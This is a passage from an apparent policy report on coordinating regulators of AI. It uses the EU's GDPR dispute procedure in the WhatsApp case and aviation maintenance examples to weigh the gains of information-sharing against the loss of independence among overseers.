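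| Joint rule | They write one rule together | Slow drafting, and any mistake binds both |
| Central management | The president or a central office directs them | One office's error or political motive affects them all |
| Lead authority | One authority handles a case and the others comment | The others depend on its speed and its evidence |
| Acceptance of equivalent rules | One authority accepts compliance with another's rule | A weakness in that rule carries over |
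| Standing forum | Authorities meet regularly to compare plans and problems | Nobody can force an agreement |

Stronger coordination requirements settle more disputes but make it harder for one authority to correct another. If the AI authority must consult the equality authority, the equality authority can warn that a hiring tool is unfair, but the AI authority can clear the tool anyway. Requiring the equality authority's consent would prevent that. But if the equality authority needed the AI authority's consent before bringing a discrimination case, a mistake by the AI authority could leave applicants with no protection.

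Joint rules suit authorities that regulate the same product. In 2010 the EPA and the US Department of Transportation issued joint standards for cars that aligned greenhouse gas limits with fuel economy rules, so carmakers could design for both at once. The agencies had to finish their analysis together, and neither could easily change its part later without disrupting the other's.

Freeman and Rossi put the most hope in presidential leadership and argue that existing political and legal checks are enough to manage conflicts with Congress. Their argument is less convincing for AI than for most fields. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, courts had little power to review the decision and outsiders could not see the evidence.

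Authorities can avoid the need for a central decision-maker by accepting another authority's rules as equivalent to their own, as the three American frontier AI laws already allow. This is safest when the accepting authority can still enforce the duty and withdraw its acceptance.

Standing forums are at the weaker end of the range. They are an inexpensive way to close gaps between regulators, but they are poorly suited to resolving open conflicts. The United Kingdom's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, for example, brings together the regulators for competition, data protection, communications and financial conduct. In the hiring tool example, a forum of this kind could bring the twelve complaints together and agree who should investigate. It could not settle a dispute in which two regulators each claimed the final say, because it has no power over its members.

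### How the EU settles data protection disputes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) combines a lead authority, required consultation, an arbiter and an appeal. If a company handles personal data in several countries, a dispute between their authorities proceeds as follows:

1. The authority in the country where the company has its main base leads the investigation and writes a draft decision.
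2. The other authorities concerned have four weeks to object, and must give relevant reasons.
3. The lead authority revises the draft or, if it won't follow an objection, refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, whose members are mainly the heads of the national authorities.
4. The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and can extend this by another month. If it still has no decision, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, and its chair breaks a tie.
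5. The lead authority issues a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

The falling majority and the chair's vote mean that the procedure always produces a result.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission led the inquiry into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data, because the messaging service has its European base in Dublin. Hunton's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* reports that the Irish draft proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities from seven countries objected. Among other things, they disputed the size of the fine and the finding that WhatsApp had met one of its transparency duties. Ireland offered compromises, but the European Data Protection Board's *Binding decision 1/2021 on the dispute arisen on the draft decision* (2021) records that no single proposal satisfied all the objectors.

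The Board found further infringements and told Ireland to increase the fine. It left the exact amount to Ireland, which set it at €225 million, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2021).

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Irish investigation and draft | 10 December 2018 to 24 December 2020 | 745 |
| Objections and attempts at compromise | 24 December 2020 to 3 June 2021 | 161 |
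| Dispute before the Board | 3 June to 28 July 2021 | 55 |
| Final Irish decision | 28 July to 20 August 2021 | 23 |

The arbiter took less than 6% of the 984 days. Most of the delay came from the lead authority's investigation, during which the other authorities had to wait.

The case shows that a lead authority doesn't have to be a single point of failure, since the other authorities changed both the findings and the fine. It doesn't show that the higher fine was correct. Researchers could compare bank examiners' ratings with later bank failures, but no later event reveals the correct fine for an unclear privacy notice.

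The Board also has limits as a safeguard. It rules only on matters that an authority has properly raised, so a mistake that every authority overlooks never reaches it. It works largely from the lead authority's file. And because its members come from the national authorities, it is likely to repeat any misunderstanding that most of them share.

Courts provide a slow check from outside this group. WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the Board's decision. In December 2022 the court refused to hear the case, reasoning that the Board's ruling was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could challenge Ireland's final decision in an Irish court. WhatsApp appealed, and according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026), it called the Board an "unelected authority" that should answer to the EU's courts.

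The EU's highest court ruled in February 2026 that WhatsApp could challenge the Board's decision in court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) explains that the decision bound the national authorities and left them no discretion over its result, so it directly affected WhatsApp. The case then went back to the General Court, so four and a half years after the Board's decision, the EU's courts had still not ruled on whether it was right. Such a delay matters more when the harm can't be undone, as with an attack on a hospital, than when a company can get a fine back.

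The EU has since tried to speed up the earlier stages, after critics complained of delays and inconsistent national procedures, according to Matheson's *New Era for Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. A new regulation will apply to cases that begin after 2 April 2027. It limits ordinary investigations to 15 months and simple ones to 12, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. By comparison, the Irish draft in the WhatsApp case took more than 24 months. The 15-month limit can be extended once, and authorities in complex cases will have to summarise the key issues and share important documents during the investigation, according to Mondaq's *Looking Forward to GDPR Enforcement*.

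This should let authorities raise objections before the lead authority has spent two years on a draft. It also means they will see the lead authority's view before forming their own. The EU's AI Act has no close equivalent, since its AI Board can advise national authorities but not bind them.

### Coordination and independence

Coordination can make overseers better informed and less independent at the same time. Kegworth illustrates both effects. The pilots needed to know what the cabin attendants had seen, but they were not told. Trimble concluded that the accident would probably not have happened if the pilots had been able to see the flames. The first officer did share his conclusion with the captain, who accepted it and so made the same mistake.

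Suppose two evaluators each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, 1% of dangerous models get past both. If the second evaluator instead sees the first one's verdict and copies it 30% of the time, judging independently otherwise, that share rises to 3.7%.

Now suppose the two evaluators share only raw evidence, such as incident reports, and this lowers each one's misses to 7% of cases. If their remaining errors are independent, they will both miss the same case about 0.5% of the time. But faulty shared evidence could mislead them both. In this example, sharing evidence reduces joint misses only if that happens in fewer than about 0.5% of cases.

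Airlines have found a way to separate the two effects. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 on which several engines failed because the same staff had serviced all three and left the same oil seals out of each. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft on long ocean routes must now have different people do the same job on each engine. The mechanics can share manuals and records of past faults, but one careless person can't disable both engines.

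No study has tested which functions AI overseers can share most safely. The following order is an inference from evidence on shared failures in engineering, AI and government.

| What overseers share | What it improves | Risk of a common error |
|---|---|---|
| A list of who is investigating what | Less duplication and less waiting for others to act | Very low |
| Complaints and incident reports | Each can see patterns that are too small to notice alone | Low, if each also collects some evidence directly |
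| Test equipment and secure access to models | Lower costs and fewer places for secrets to leak | Moderate, because one fault can mislead everyone |
| Test methods and lists of dangers | Results are easier to compare | High, because all may overlook the same danger |
| Provisional conclusions | Disputes come to light early | High, unless each has already recorded its own view |
| The power to decide | Companies get one answer | Highest, because nobody else can act on a missed danger |

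Overseers can reduce some of these risks by choosing carefully when to share information. In the running example, the safety team, the evaluator and the regulator could pool incident reports from the start, but each choose its own tests and write down its verdict before comparing it with the others. The arbiter would then have separate pieces of evidence to weigh if they disagreed, and any agreement would be stronger evidence than if they had planned the tests together.

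Courts may already make a similar distinction. Freeman and Rossi expect American judges to give more weight to a policy when coordination has improved the analysis behind it, but not merely because several agencies support it.

Shared rules are a harder case. When overseers apply a common standard, the company has only one to meet, but a danger the standard omits can get past every overseer, as can happen with the definition that the three American state laws share. At least one overseer should therefore have the power to object to dangers outside the standard.
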